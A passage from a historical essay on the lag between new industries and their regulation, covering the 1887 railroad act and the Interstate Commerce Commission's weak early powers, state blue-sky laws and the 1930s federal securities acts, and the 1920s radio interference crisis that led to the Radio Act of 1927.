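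Poole and Rosenthal replied that a member's general politics predicted his vote better than his district's economics did. They measured general politics by placing each member on two scales derived from his whole voting record. On the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills, district economics classified 81% of votes correctly and general politics 92%, while guessing that everyone would side with the majority gave 56%. On final passage, district economics classified 82% correctly and general politics 84%, about the same as the 83% from guessing the majority, so we can learn little from that vote about who wanted the Act.

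The vote divided more clearly by region. Members from the former Confederacy preferred Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, and without them it would have lost by 77 to 100. The bill won only 18% of mid-Atlantic votes and 5% of New England votes. This counts against Benson's account if his merchants wanted strict prohibitions, but they may have been content with Cullom's commission, and three quarters of the mid-Atlantic members who voted supported the final compromise. The evidence against Kolko's account is stronger, because members from districts with more profitable railroads were less likely to vote for the compromise.

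That last result also counts against the bargaining account, under which railroad interests should have favored the final bill. Still, the Act looks like a bargain, because it contained both the prohibitions that the South and much of the farm belt wanted and the commission that most northeastern members preferred. We can't tell from the votes whether short-haul shippers and railroads made that bargain.

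### Britain's earlier laws

Britain's first intercity railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and Parliament passed its first general railway law, the Railway Regulation Act, in 1840. That law dealt mainly with safety. It required companies to notify the Board of Trade, a government department, before opening a line, and allowed the department to send inspectors. The Railway and Canal Traffic Act of 1854 is closer to the American law because it banned undue preference among customers. Parliament passed it 24 years after the first intercity line opened and 33 years before Congress acted, but left enforcement to the ordinary courts until 1873.

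Parliament had an advantage over any American legislature because it had authorized the railway companies by its own Acts and its authority covered the whole of their routes.

### The first three dates for American railroads

- *Start of wide use*: about 1855, when railroads linked Chicago to the Atlantic ports and rates were already a public issue.
- *First official notice*: 1867, by which time two state senates had investigated.
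- *Enactment*: 4 February 1887.

The recognition lag was about 12 years and the decision lag about 20. If only federal recognition counts, starting with the Senate report of 1874, the lags were about 19 and 13 years. The implementation lag continued after 1887 because the commission could not enforce its own orders.

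## Securities: laws that follow crashes

By the time the stock market crashed in October 1929, 46 of the 48 American states had laws against dishonest sales of stocks and bonds. A House committee had proposed federal rules for stock exchanges more than sixteen years before the crash. Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, 43 months after the crash, and the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934, 55 months after it. Officials already knew about the swindles, so the crash's main effect was to weaken the opposition to a federal law.

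### State laws and the gap between them

Investors lost some $15 million to the stock promoter Burr Brothers, including about $500,000 from Kansas, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission Historical Society. The scheme infuriated Joseph Dolley, a small-town banker who had become the state's bank commissioner. He surveyed the Kansas banks and argued that their customers were withdrawing deposits to buy securities. He then helped the legislature write a licensing law. It took effect on 10 March 1911, according to the Pennsylvania Securities Commission's *PA Securities Regulators Observe 100 Years of Investor Protection* (2011).

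Under the Kansas law, most sellers of securities had to file information with Dolley and wait for his permission. He could give it only if he judged that the security "promises a fair return". Such laws became known as blue-sky laws, after promoters who would supposedly sell shares in the sky. Kansas passed the first general one, though Allen Matkins' *No Blue Sky For Almost A Half Century* points out that Nevada had already regulated mining securities in 1909.

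Twenty-four other states had passed blue-sky laws by the end of 1913, as Mahoney and Mei (2025) report in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*. In the first two years of the Kansas law, 111 companies applied to sell securities in the state and 49 got permission. Dolley claimed to have blocked hundreds of dubious ventures. Ress (2023), in *The Kansas Blue Sky Act of 1911*, doubts this because the fees Dolley's office collected suggest a smaller operation. The office shut down a Ponzi scheme and two suspect irrigation offerings, but could not stop Kansans from falling for a fake railroad promotion.

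The Investment Bankers Association fought these laws in the legislatures and the courts. It did well in states where it had many members, and it opposed a New York proposal in 1913. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, it had less success in smaller states, where many of the sellers were outsiders or sold by mail. In *Hall v. Geiger-Jones Co.*, decided in January 1917, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Ohio's licensing law, even for dealers selling securities from other states. The Court did not decide when a security sent into a state stops being part of interstate commerce.

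A state could therefore license salesmen who came to town, but it had much less control over sales made by mail. Suppose a New York broker wrote to a customer in Kansas, who sent back an order. Mahoney and Mei explain that, on the most common view, the contract was made where the broker accepted the order, so only New York's law applied. The states had run into a similar problem with railroad rates.

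New York's law was one of the weakest. The state passed the Martin Act in April 1921, after a wave of frauds on people who had started buying shares in the patriotic mood after the First World War. The bill summary for the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (1921) shows that the attorney general could investigate suspected fraud, question witnesses under oath and ask a court for an injunction. Sellers did not have to register anything beforehand. In a letter of support mentioned in the summary, a trust company executive reported that the Private Bankers Association approved.

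The bankers had reason to approve of the law. *The History of the Obscure Law Eliot Spitzer Is Using* (Thompson, 2004) describes a deliberately weakened law that let big financial firms avoid registration while the state went after small swindlers. For four years New York spent almost nothing enforcing it. When the attorney general tried to enforce it in 1923, he was hampered by a clause that gave immunity to anyone who testified. New York City's district attorney compared the law's teeth to "an ill-fitting set of false teeth". Enforcement became serious only in 1925, under a new attorney general, Albert Ottinger, who persuaded the legislature to narrow the immunity.

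### The federal proposals of 1913

In 1912 and 1913 a House committee under Arsène Pujo investigated whether a few New York bankers controlled the country's credit. The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) puts average share sales on the New York Stock Exchange at $15.5 billion a year. The committee considered only a small part of this to be investment and thought most of the rest was no different in effect from gambling. The exchange replied that it merely provided a meeting place for its members and should keep the freedom of a private club.

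The committee doubted that Congress could regulate stock exchanges in general, so it proposed using a power that Congress clearly had, control of the mail and of interstate telegraph and telephone lines. An exchange that failed to meet certain conditions would lose the use of all three. Most of those conditions reappeared in some form in the laws of the 1930s.

| Pujo proposal, 1913 | Federal law, 1933–34 |
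|---|---|
| Listed companies publish verified accounts and promoters' commissions | Companies disclose these when selling new securities (1933), and listed companies file regular reports (1934) |
| Buyers pay at least 20% of the price up front | The Federal Reserve Board limits borrowing to buy shares (1934) |
| Exchanges prohibit price manipulation | Congress prohibits it directly (1934) |
| Exchanges incorporate under state law | No equivalent |
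| Exchanges that do not comply lose the mail, telegraph and telephone | Exchanges must register before using the mail or interstate commerce (1934) |

Congress did not act on these proposals. A Senate committee held a hearing on a stock exchange bill soon afterwards, but neither that bill nor any later one became law before the crash. *The Work of the Stock Exchange* praised the hearing as fair but dismissed the Pujo inquiry as biased and partisan. The Pujo committee had not finished its investigation because it could not get access to the national banks' books. The Senate did not pass a bill to open them, and the president would not order an official to obtain the information.

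### From the crash to the two Acts

By November 1929 the market had lost about $26 billion in value, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239*. Prices kept falling for most of the next three years, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, bottomed out in July 1932 at 89% below its 1929 peak. By then nearly a quarter of American workers had no job.

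Republicans lost their large House majority in the November 1930 elections, and Democrats controlled the chamber when it met in December 1931. The Senate and the presidency stayed Republican until the November 1932 elections, which brought in Franklin Roosevelt and Democratic majorities in both chambers.

The Senate's inquiry into the stock market began between those elections, on 2 March 1932, more than two years after the crash. President Herbert Hoover had asked for it because he suspected "bear raiders", traders who drive prices down for profit, of undermining his efforts to support the market. He was not trying to protect people from buying bad shares. Richard Whitney, president of the exchange, told the senators that it was "a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. The inquiry made little progress for eleven months, while bankers refused to hand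 over records and witnesses evaded questions.

In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel. Pecora subpoenaed the records that the Pujo committee had never seen, and called famous bankers so that reporters would come. Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City, the country's second largest bank, admitted earning over $1.2 million in 1929 and selling shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. His bank had also issued $50 million in stock and, without telling the investors, used the money to buy control of Cuban sugar interests that had defaulted on its loans. Mitchell resigned soon after testifying.

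Edgar Brown, a customer, then described how the bank's brokers had persuaded him to exchange $225,000 in government bonds for a stock portfolio. When prices began to fall and he wanted to sell, they shamed him into holding on, and he lost everything. Members of the public wrote to the committee about their own losses. The crash had harmed millions of people who didn't know who was responsible, and the hearings gave them particular bankers to blame.

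Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, during a banking panic, and signed the Securities Act twelve weeks later, on 27 May. J.P. Morgan Jr. testified at the Pecora hearings that same month, when the bill was nearly finished, so his testimony could have had little effect on it. The hearings had more time to influence the Securities Exchange Act. A petition from Maryland opposed that Act in defence of "the liberty to lose one's money in one's own way", but the Senate Historical Office describes the opposition as weak. Roosevelt signed the Act on 6 June 1934, ten days before Pecora's committee issued its final report.

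### Why the SEC could act at once

The Securities Act applies to new securities. A company selling them must file a registration statement describing its business, its accounts and the terms of the sale, and give buyers the main facts. Federal officials check what the company discloses but offer no opinion on whether the investment is good (Legal History Blog, 2009). Roosevelt's drafters rejected the Kansas approach, in which an official judged each investment's merits, in favor of a British model of public disclosure. The Securities Exchange Act covers trading after the first sale. It created the SEC, a five-member commission, and required stock exchanges to register with it.

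The 1933 Act could bind companies without years of rulemaking because the statute itself prohibited selling unregistered securities through the mail or across state lines. A registration statement normally took effect 20 days after filing, but the regulator could block the sale with a stop order if the statement was false or incomplete. A company had little to gain from stalling because it had to satisfy the regulator before it could raise any money. Under the car standards of the 1960s, by contrast, manufacturers could keep selling cars while they fought a new rule in court.

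The SEC also inherited a working system. The Federal Trade Commission had run securities registration since July 1933, and its securities staff moved to the SEC in 1934. Pecora became one of the first commissioners, according to the Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2025). The SEC could in practice close an exchange by suspending its registration, and it could require changes to many of an exchange's rules. Firms could challenge its orders in court, and it had to ask a court for an injunction against fraud. But it could stop a new securities issue by its own order, while the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 had depended on judges to enforce its decisions.

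### Three centuries of crashes and laws

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), the legal historian Stuart Banner reviewed about 300 years of English and American history and argued that new securities laws usually follow crashes. For the eighteenth century, he compared the years when British share prices fell for a sustained period with the years when Parliament considered new regulation.

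| Falling prices | Parliament considers regulation |
|---|---|
| 1720 | Early 1720s |
| 1733–34 | 1733–34 |
| 1746–48 | 1746 |
| 1753–56 | 1756 |
| 1758–62 | None listed |
| Early 1770s | 1771 and 1773 |

These declines cover only about a third of the years from 1720 to 1773, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. For America, Banner cites a New York law of 1792, passed after a crash that year, and the federal Acts of the 1930s. He did not run a statistical test, and he admits that some crashes brought no new laws and some laws came without a crash.

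Banner's explanation starts with a suspicion of stock trading that is as old as the market. Critics in the 1690s already called trading wasteful and dishonest. In good times, too many people are making money for that view to prevail, but when prices fall, many of the market's defenders become critics. By contrast, Banner found no burst of regulation that he could plausibly trace to the telegraph or the telephone, though traders quickly adopted both.

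If the Bubble Act of 1720 counts as securities regulation, Banner went too far in claiming that all English securities regulation of that century followed price declines. The Act prohibited companies from raising money from the public through transferable shares unless they had a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. Parliament passed it in June, while the South Sea Company's shares were still rising, and they collapsed in September. Many historians think the company wanted the law to stop smaller ventures from competing for investors' money. A publisher's summary of Banner's later book, *Anglo-American Securities Regulation* (Banner, 1998), also describes a "moderately effective" system of regulation under Queen Anne, who died in 1714, six years before the crash.

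The blue-sky laws are a larger exception. Half the states adopted one between 1911 and 1913 without a recent crash. The panic of 1907 was several years old, and it had not led to a federal securities law even at the time. Mahoney (2003), in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, found that states with strong progressive lobbies were more likely to adopt a law, while the type of law depended more on how many small banks the state had. Those banks competed with securities salesmen for savings, and stricter laws raised the banks' profits.

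Banner's mechanism can explain Kansas even without a crash, his usual trigger. The people who profited from selling securities there were mostly outsiders with little influence, so the legislature could act without waiting for them to be weakened. New York's financial firms were powerful enough to get a weak law in 1921, even though share prices had been falling since late 1919.

### What a sudden event adds

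The political scientist John Kingdon offered a broader account of why laws pass when they do. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains his three "streams": recognition that a problem needs fixing, the development of policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. A law has its best chance when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window.

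In 1913 Congress had a documented problem and a set of proposals but not enough political support. The crash made the problem urgent, but support was still lacking while Hoover was president, and the window did not open fully until March 1933. Kingdon's account therefore explains the 43-month delay better than Banner's, which gives no particular reason to expect such a long wait after prices fell. But Kingdon's account is also easier to fit to any case afterwards, since an observer can nearly always find three streams once a law has passed.

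Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied "focusing events", sudden, harmful events that draw attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), he used natural disasters and industrial accidents to show that most such events change which issues dominate a field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to keep the issue small.

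Disasters differ in how much they change policy. According to the publisher's description of Birkland's *After Disaster*, outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanups. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and the politics of nuclear power were already polarized. The crash of 1929 resembled the oil spill in that its losses were enormous and visible, but it resembled Three Mile Island in that some of the causes were hard to see. The evidence of misconduct behind some of the losses was in the banks' private records until Pecora obtained them.

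### Cause or date?

What a legislature was doing just before an event can help show whether the event caused a law or only affected its timing. Both chambers of Congress had passed railroad bills before the *Wabash* ruling, and President Johnson had proposed car safety legislation before General Motors admitted investigating Ralph Nader. In October 1929, no comparable securities bill was close to passing. The crash and the slump that followed were therefore probably a cause of the federal securities laws, rather than just speeding them up by a year or two.

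There isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of falling share prices on the 1930s laws from that of the Depression. Voters who removed Hoover in 1932 were angry about unemployment and bank failures as well as losses on stocks. The crash of October 1987 suggests that a fall in prices is not enough to bring about major legislation. Share prices dropped by more than a fifth in one day, but the economy kept growing, and Congress passed nothing on the scale of the 1930s laws.

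Scandals may prompt new securities laws as much as crashes do. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How well does financial reg work* summarizes a study of 200 years of corporate scandals, which found that new rules tend to follow misconduct, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the fraud at Enron. The 1930s had both a crash and a scandal. Without Pecora's evidence, Congress might still have passed a disclosure law in 1933, but it would have had a weaker case for putting the exchanges under a commission.

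### The four dates for American securities

- *Start of wide use*: about 1910, when promoters were selling shares to small savers across the country.
- *First official notice*: March 1911, when the Kansas law took effect.
- *Enactment*: 27 May 1933.
- *Effective powers*: July 1933, when the Federal Trade Commission could first stop a sale.

The recognition lag was about a year, the decision lag 22 years and the implementation lag two months. The decision lag for the exchanges was similar, about 21 years from the Pujo report to the Act of 1934, which required them to register by 1 October of that year.

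The start of wide use is the least certain date. Big industrial companies had sold shares to the public since the 1890s, but many Americans bought their first shares only after the First World War. Counting from 1919 would shorten the total lag from about 23 years to 14 and make the recognition lag negative, because Kansas acted eight years earlier.

The crash is a trigger rather than one of the four dates, but it splits the decision lag into 18 years and seven months before October 1929 and 43 months after it. The second period shows how quickly Congress responded once the opposition had weakened. The full lag, counted from 1911, is about six times as long and includes the years when investors had only the state laws to protect them.

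## Radio: an industry that asked to be regulated

American radio companies were asking for more federal regulation by the spring of 1922, less than 18 months after regular broadcasting began. Securities firms fought federal regulation of their industry until the crash of 1929 weakened them. Radio regulation faced no comparable opposition, but Congress still took almost five years to pass a law.

Firms may want a regulator when they can't solve a problem without controlling what their competitors do. A broadcaster that keeps to its own wavelength can still lose its audience if another station starts using the same one. Airlines, by contrast, wanted federal rules to reassure passengers, and some railroads stood to gain from the 1887 Act. Established firms may also want a regulator to keep newcomers out. The motive is often hard to identify, because limiting the number of stations reduces both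 interference and competition.

Regulation can come sooner when an industry supports it, because its members report the harm themselves and have little reason to fight the bill. They may even follow an official's instructions before the law requires them to, as most broadcasters did from 1923 to 1926.

### How stations interfere

A receiver picks out a station by its frequency, the number of waves the station sends each second. Engineers of the 1920s measured frequency in kilocycles, or thousands of waves per second. If two stations within range use the same frequency, listeners hear both at once. If the frequencies differ slightly, the waves also produce a tone whose frequency equals the difference. Stations at 1,000 and 1,002 kilocycles, for example, produce a whistle of 2,000 cycles per second, which people can easily hear.

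Stations therefore had to stay about 10 kilocycles apart, which left American broadcasters about 90 channels. A station broadcasting halfway between two channels could spoil reception on both. Stations in the same city had to be about 50 kilocycles apart because their signals were so strong.

### A law written for telegraphy

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy, which ships and shore stations used to send each other messages. Anyone transmitting across state lines needed a license from the Secretary of Commerce. The Act set the technical rules itself and reserved the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters for the government. It did not say that the secretary could refuse a license to a qualified applicant. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) likens the license to free membership in a club whose members could use the band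 as much as they liked. This did no harm at first because there were few messages.

On 2 November 1920 station KDKA in Pittsburgh began regular broadcasts with the results of the presidential election. Its owner, Westinghouse, hoped the broadcasts would sell more receivers. According to figures in Hazlett, the country had 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921, 137 by March 1922 and 576 at the end of 1922.

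Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, held a national radio conference every year from 1922 to 1925. He opened the first by saying that he knew of few other cases in which everyone concerned wanted the government to have more power. The delegates asked Congress to give him adequate legal authority, in a resolution printed in the Radio Service Bulletin (1922). Hoover made the same case in an article in *Radio Broadcast* magazine, where he called the situation "simply intolerable".

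The courts then showed how little authority Hoover had. He had refused to renew the license of Intercity, which sent telegraph messages between New York and other cities, because he could not find a wavelength it could use without interfering with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc.* (1923), the D.C. Circuit held that he had to issue the license, though he could choose the wavelength and hours that would cause the least interference.

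For the next three years Hoover assigned wavelengths and hours, and sometimes ignored the ruling by leaving new applications unprocessed. Most broadcasters went along, and the number of stations stayed below 600 at least until August 1924. Hoover told the 1925 conference that there were no channels left, and that half a dozen good stations broadcasting full time would serve a community better than 18 sharing time.

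The arrangement collapsed when one company refused to cooperate. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had a license to broadcast near Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other times and moved to 329.5 meters, one of six wavelengths that Hoover's department had informally left to Canada, so the government prosecuted the company.

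On 16 April 1926, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for Zenith in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. Judge Wilkerson held that Congress had written the regulations into the Act and withheld the power to add others. He also asked what standard Congress had given the secretary for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

The two rulings conflicted, since the earlier one had let Hoover choose wavelengths. He asked the Justice Department for an opinion instead of appealing. On 8 July 1926, the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed with the *Zenith* ruling. Hoover now had to license every applicant and could not assign their wavelengths.

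### From July 1926 to the Radio Act

About 250 new stations went on the air before Congress acted. Some older stations raised their power fivefold to tenfold, and many moved to whichever wavelength suited them. By early 1927 there were 732 stations for 89 channels, or about eight per channel, according to the Federal Radio Commission (1927), the agency Congress created to deal with the problem. The Commission found 129 stations broadcasting between the regular channels and 41 on or overlapping the Canadian ones. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell thought the interference might make a listener suppose he had bought "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles" instead of a radio.

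On 8 December 1926 Congress limited broadcasting licenses to 90 days and required stations to sign away any claim to own a wavelength. President Calvin Coolidge signed the full Radio Act eleven weeks later, on 23 February 1927. The Act gave a five-member commission the authority that Hoover had lacked. The commission could set each station's wavelength, power and hours, and could refuse a license unless the station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". According to the Federal Judicial Center, a license could last up to three years, and a rejected applicant could appeal to a court with broad discretion to revise the decision.

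The House had wanted the secretary to issue licenses, while the Senate preferred a commission. Under the compromise, the commission would issue them for one year and then hand most of the work to the secretary. Congress extended the commission's mandate in 1928 and again in 1929, before making it indefinite.

### A commission without lawyers or engineers

The commission first met on 15 March 1927, in rooms borrowed from Hoover's department. It had almost no money at first. The Act let it draw on whatever the Commerce Department had not spent on enforcing the old radio laws. For the year to June 1928 it had about $102,000, according to the Federal Radio Commission (1928). It had no legal division until June 1928 and no engineering division until August, so it borrowed experts from elsewhere in the government.

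By the end of November 1927, two of the first five commissioners had died and a third had resigned. For several months afterwards, Eugene Sykes was the only commissioner the Senate had confirmed.

Even so, the commission could use its main powers almost immediately. From 24 April 1927, an unlicensed broadcaster faced a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. That day the commission gave existing stations temporary permits, which required the 129 stations broadcasting between regular channels to move onto them. It also cleared American stations from the Canadian wavelengths. In June it gave nearly every station a new assignment, on licenses that lasted only 60 days so that it could correct mistakes.

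These changes helped in the big cities, but listeners across much of the countryside still heard whistles. The commission had said when it announced the June plan that no scheme could end interference unless at least 400 stations closed. But the Act provided no way to buy stations out, and the commissioners worried that closing them arbitrarily would be unconstitutional.

Congress made the job harder in March 1928 with the Davis amendment, which required the commission to divide licenses, wavelengths, hours and power equally among five zones of the country that differed greatly in size. The commission then told 164 stations to show that they deserved to stay on the air. It closed 26 after considering their cases, 36 gave up their licenses or failed to defend them, and 81 received no penalty.

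The general reallocation took effect on 11 November 1928. It set aside 40 channels, eight for each zone, for powerful stations that rural listeners could hear without interference. Most of the other channels went to weaker stations, which had to share them. A majority of the commissioners expected 80% of the channels to allow excellent reception. Chairman Ira Robinson voted against the plan because he thought Congress had wanted gradual changes and that some stations would get too much power.

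### Did radio need a regulator?

The traditional answer is that only a regulator could stop the interference. In 1943 Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, argued that regulation had been as vital to radio as traffic control was to the automobile. He reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government had to choose who got them.

The economist Ronald Coase rejected this argument in 1959. He pointed out that nearly every resource is scarce. Two people can't use the same land as a wheat field and a parking lot, but nobody concludes that a commission should assign all land. Landowners can exclude others, and buyers compete on price. Coase thought that frequencies could be owned and sold the same way, and that Congress had misunderstood the problem.

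Hazlett agrees with Coase about property rights but disagrees about Congress, arguing that legislators understood those rights and rejected them. His main evidence is an Illinois court case. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued a local rival that had moved close to its wavelength. The Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, spent money on the station and built up an audience that knew where to find it. In November 1926, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, the judge ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away.

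If other courts had followed, a broadcaster could have claimed a vacant frequency by using it, much as a settler could claim land. In Hazlett's account, neither the big broadcasters nor the politicians wanted this, because licensing protected existing stations from newcomers and gave politicians influence over a powerful new medium. He suspects that Hoover accepted the *Zenith* ruling without appealing because disorder would push Congress to act. Licenses were also free, and Hazlett cites estimates that those held by American television stations in 1975 were worth about $858 million a year, in 1985 dollars.

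Congress's resolution of December 1926 supports Hazlett against Coase. Three weeks after the *Oak Leaves* decision, Congress made stations waive ownership of their wavelengths, so the idea of owning one had almost certainly occurred to legislators.

The evidence on motives is less clear. In *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), Moss and Fein accept that Congress knew about the property option, but argue that it had a public-spirited reason to refuse it. Anyone could start another newspaper, but radio frequencies were limited, and a few rich owners might buy them up and dominate political debate. Hoover had warned Congress in 1924 against letting any one group control radio. Moss and Fein also ask why politicians who simply wanted power over valuable businesses would not have regulated every industry in the same way.

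The commission's early record fits both accounts. At its first hearings, radio industry representatives all opposed widening the broadcast band, which would have made room for more stations. Hazlett's theory predicts this opposition, but the commission said it left the band alone to avoid inconveniencing listeners. It also told several hundred would-be broadcasters that it had no room for them. This protected existing stations, but the band was already overcrowded.

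*Oak Leaves* is weak evidence that the courts would have solved the problem by themselves. *Radio Broadcast* welcomed the decision but noted that it came from a court of limited jurisdiction, and it expected many more lawsuits. A judge in Chicago could settle a dispute between two local stations much more easily than one among eight stations in eight states. Five months after the ruling, the commission still found 129 stations between channels. However, the courts had had little time, and Congress intervened before anyone could see how well they would handle the problem.

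Congress first let the commission's successor, the Federal Communications Commission, auction licenses in 1993, but not those for radio and television stations (Hazlett, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*). *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) reports that auctions have since become the normal way to award wireless licenses. The auctions' success supports Coase's case for using prices, but it doesn't show that radio could have done without a regulator in 1927, because a public agency still defines the licenses and runs the auctions.

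### The four dates for American radio

- *Start of wide use*: March 1922, when the number of stations passed 100.
- *First official notice*: April 1922, when Hoover's first conference adopted its final report.
- *Enactment*: 23 February 1927.
- *Effective powers*: 24 April 1927, when the commission could first enforce its assignments with penalties.

The total lag was five years and one month: one month of recognition lag, 58 months of decision lag and two months of implementation lag. Counting from KDKA's first broadcast would make the total almost six and a half years. Counting to the reallocation of November 1928 would make the implementation lag nearly 21 months, but the commission was already moving stations by order in 1927.

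The industry's support made the recognition lag very short, but the decision lag was still about as long as the one for aviation. Hoover's informal system probably contributed to the delay, because Congress had little reason to hurry while most stations obeyed him. After Donovan's opinion ended that system, Congress passed a law in seven and a half months.

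## The Interstate Commerce Commission after 1887: an agency without effective powers

Congress founded the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads, but for more than nineteen years the agency could not bind a railroad without first asking a judge. The regulatory lag therefore continued through those years, even though the agency existed. By comparison, the Federal Radio Commission could enforce its orders with penalties two months after Congress created it.

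### How a railroad could ignore an order

On 27 June 1892 the merchants of Troy, Alabama, complained to the Commission about their freight rates. The railroads charged 47 cents to carry 100 pounds of cotton from Troy to Savannah and other Atlantic ports. They charged only 40 cents from Montgomery, even though it was farther away and its cotton passed through Troy on one of the lines. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, and the court report sets out each stage.

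The Commission heard the evidence and on 15 August 1893 ordered the railroads to keep Troy's rates within certain limits. The railroads ignored the order, which had no force by itself, so the Commission sued in the federal circuit court in Alabama. The court took new testimony, said the case was no longer the one the Commission had heard, and dismissed the suit. The Commission lost its first appeal in June 1896 and its second, in the Supreme Court, on 8 November 1897. By then Troy's merchants had waited five years and four months without getting any relief.

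Under the 1887 Act, the Commission's findings were only "prima facie evidence", meaning that a court would accept them unless the railroad rebutted them. *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model of Administrative Law* (Merrill, 2011) explains that judges therefore let railroads introduce new evidence and often decided cases on a record the Commission had never seen. This gave railroads good reason to say little at the Commission's hearing and save their best evidence for court. *The Trans-Missouri Case* (Landry and Stone, 2003) reports that many did so, and that courts reversed many orders after hearing all the facts.

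The Commission also had trouble getting evidence. In the early 1890s the Supreme Court ruled that witnesses could refuse to incriminate themselves unless they had complete immunity from prosecution. Congress changed the law to provide that immunity, but the Court did not confirm until 1896 that the Commission could compel testimony on those terms.

Merrill cites an average of four years from complaint to final judgment. Shippers could not save time by going straight to court over an unreasonable rate, because the Supreme Court required them to start with the Commission. In 1901 the Court added that if new evidence undermined an order, the trial court should normally send the case back to the Commission, which could mean repeating much of the process.

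### The rulings of 1896 and 1897

The Commission's first major defeat came on 30 March 1896, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, usually called the Social Circle case after a town in Georgia. A Cincinnati buggy maker had begun the case in October 1889. The justices upheld the Commission's objection to a higher charge for a shorter haul, but rejected its limit on the rate to Atlanta. They also found nothing in the Act that let the Commission set rates.

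The U.S. Supreme Court settled that question in May 1897 in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, known as the Maximum Rate case. Three years earlier, the Commission had ordered more than 20 companies to cap their rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to eight southern cities. For example, they could charge no more than 86 cents per 100 pounds for the most expensive class of freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta.

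Justice David Brewer called judging a past rate a judicial act and prescribing a future one a legislative act. He quoted the laws of states such as Georgia and Illinois, which expressly directed their commissions to set rates. Congress could have copied that language but had not. The 1887 Act also let a railroad raise its own rates after ten days' public notice, which made little sense if the Commission was supposed to set them. Brewer also found a July 1887 decision in which the Commission itself denied having a general power to set rates.

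Brewer's reading of the statute was reasonable, but it left the Commission with very little to enforce. If a railroad charged a dollar and the Commission thought 86 cents was fair, the Commission could only condemn the dollar rate. The railroad could then charge 99 cents and wait for another complaint. George Edmunds, who argued the Commission's side, said that ordering a railroad to be reasonable without naming a figure would amount to "a moral lecture".

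The Troy case, decided six months later, weakened the 1887 Act's short-haul rule, which applied only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". The Court held that competition could make conditions different, and Montgomery had a navigable river and more railroads than Troy. Competition was the usual reason for cheap long hauls, so the exception covered much of what Congress had meant to stop, although the Court said competition would not excuse every such rate. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that the decision went far to make the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

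By every count, the railroads won nearly all the Commission cases that reached the Supreme Court, but the figure textbooks often repeat, 15 of 16 by 1905, is unreliable. Textbooks usually don't list the cases, and other counts differ. An encyclopedia entry, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, gives the Commission one successful appeal between 1897 and 1906. Landry and Stone also credit it with one victory, but they mean the *Trans-Missouri* case, which was a federal antitrust suit against a group of railroads that fixed rates together, not a suit to enforce a Commission order. The Social Circle case is a win or a loss depending on which half we count.

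### What Congress added between 1903 and 1910

The Elkins Act of 1903 made any departure from the published rate an offense, both for the railroad and for the shipper who took the rebate. Many railroads welcomed the law because rebates cost them money. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that year that government lawyers could now sue at the Commission's request without waiting for it to hold a hearing and issue an order, but the Act did not let the Commission set rates.

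According to Merrill, the railroads wanted Congress to legalize pools and create a special court to review the Commission's orders. But small shippers in the South and West wanted the Commission to set rates with as little interference from judges as possible. President Theodore Roosevelt campaigned on railroad reform in 1904, and in 1906 he backed a bill that the Commission had drafted and Representative William Hepburn introduced.

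Roosevelt signed the Hepburn Act on 29 June 1906. The Commission could now set a maximum rate after a complaint, and its orders took effect after 30 days unless a court suspended them or set them aside. A railroad that wanted to block an order had to sue and persuade a judge quickly. The Act also let the Commission inspect railroads' accounts and prescribe how they were kept.

The Senate debated the bill for four months. The historian Gabriel Kolko considered the drama exaggerated, but Merrill thinks he overlooked the importance of making orders binding before a lawsuit. Nearly all the senators accepted that change but fought over how closely judges could review an order, because a railroad that had to sue would lose little if the court then reheard the whole case. The Act left the matter mostly to the courts. Between 1907 and 1910, the Supreme Court stopped retrying the facts and began reviewing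 the Commission's decisions much as an appeals court reviews a trial. In January 1910, for example, it reversed a lower court and sided with the Commission by six votes to one in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Illinois Central Railroad Company* (Ballotpedia).

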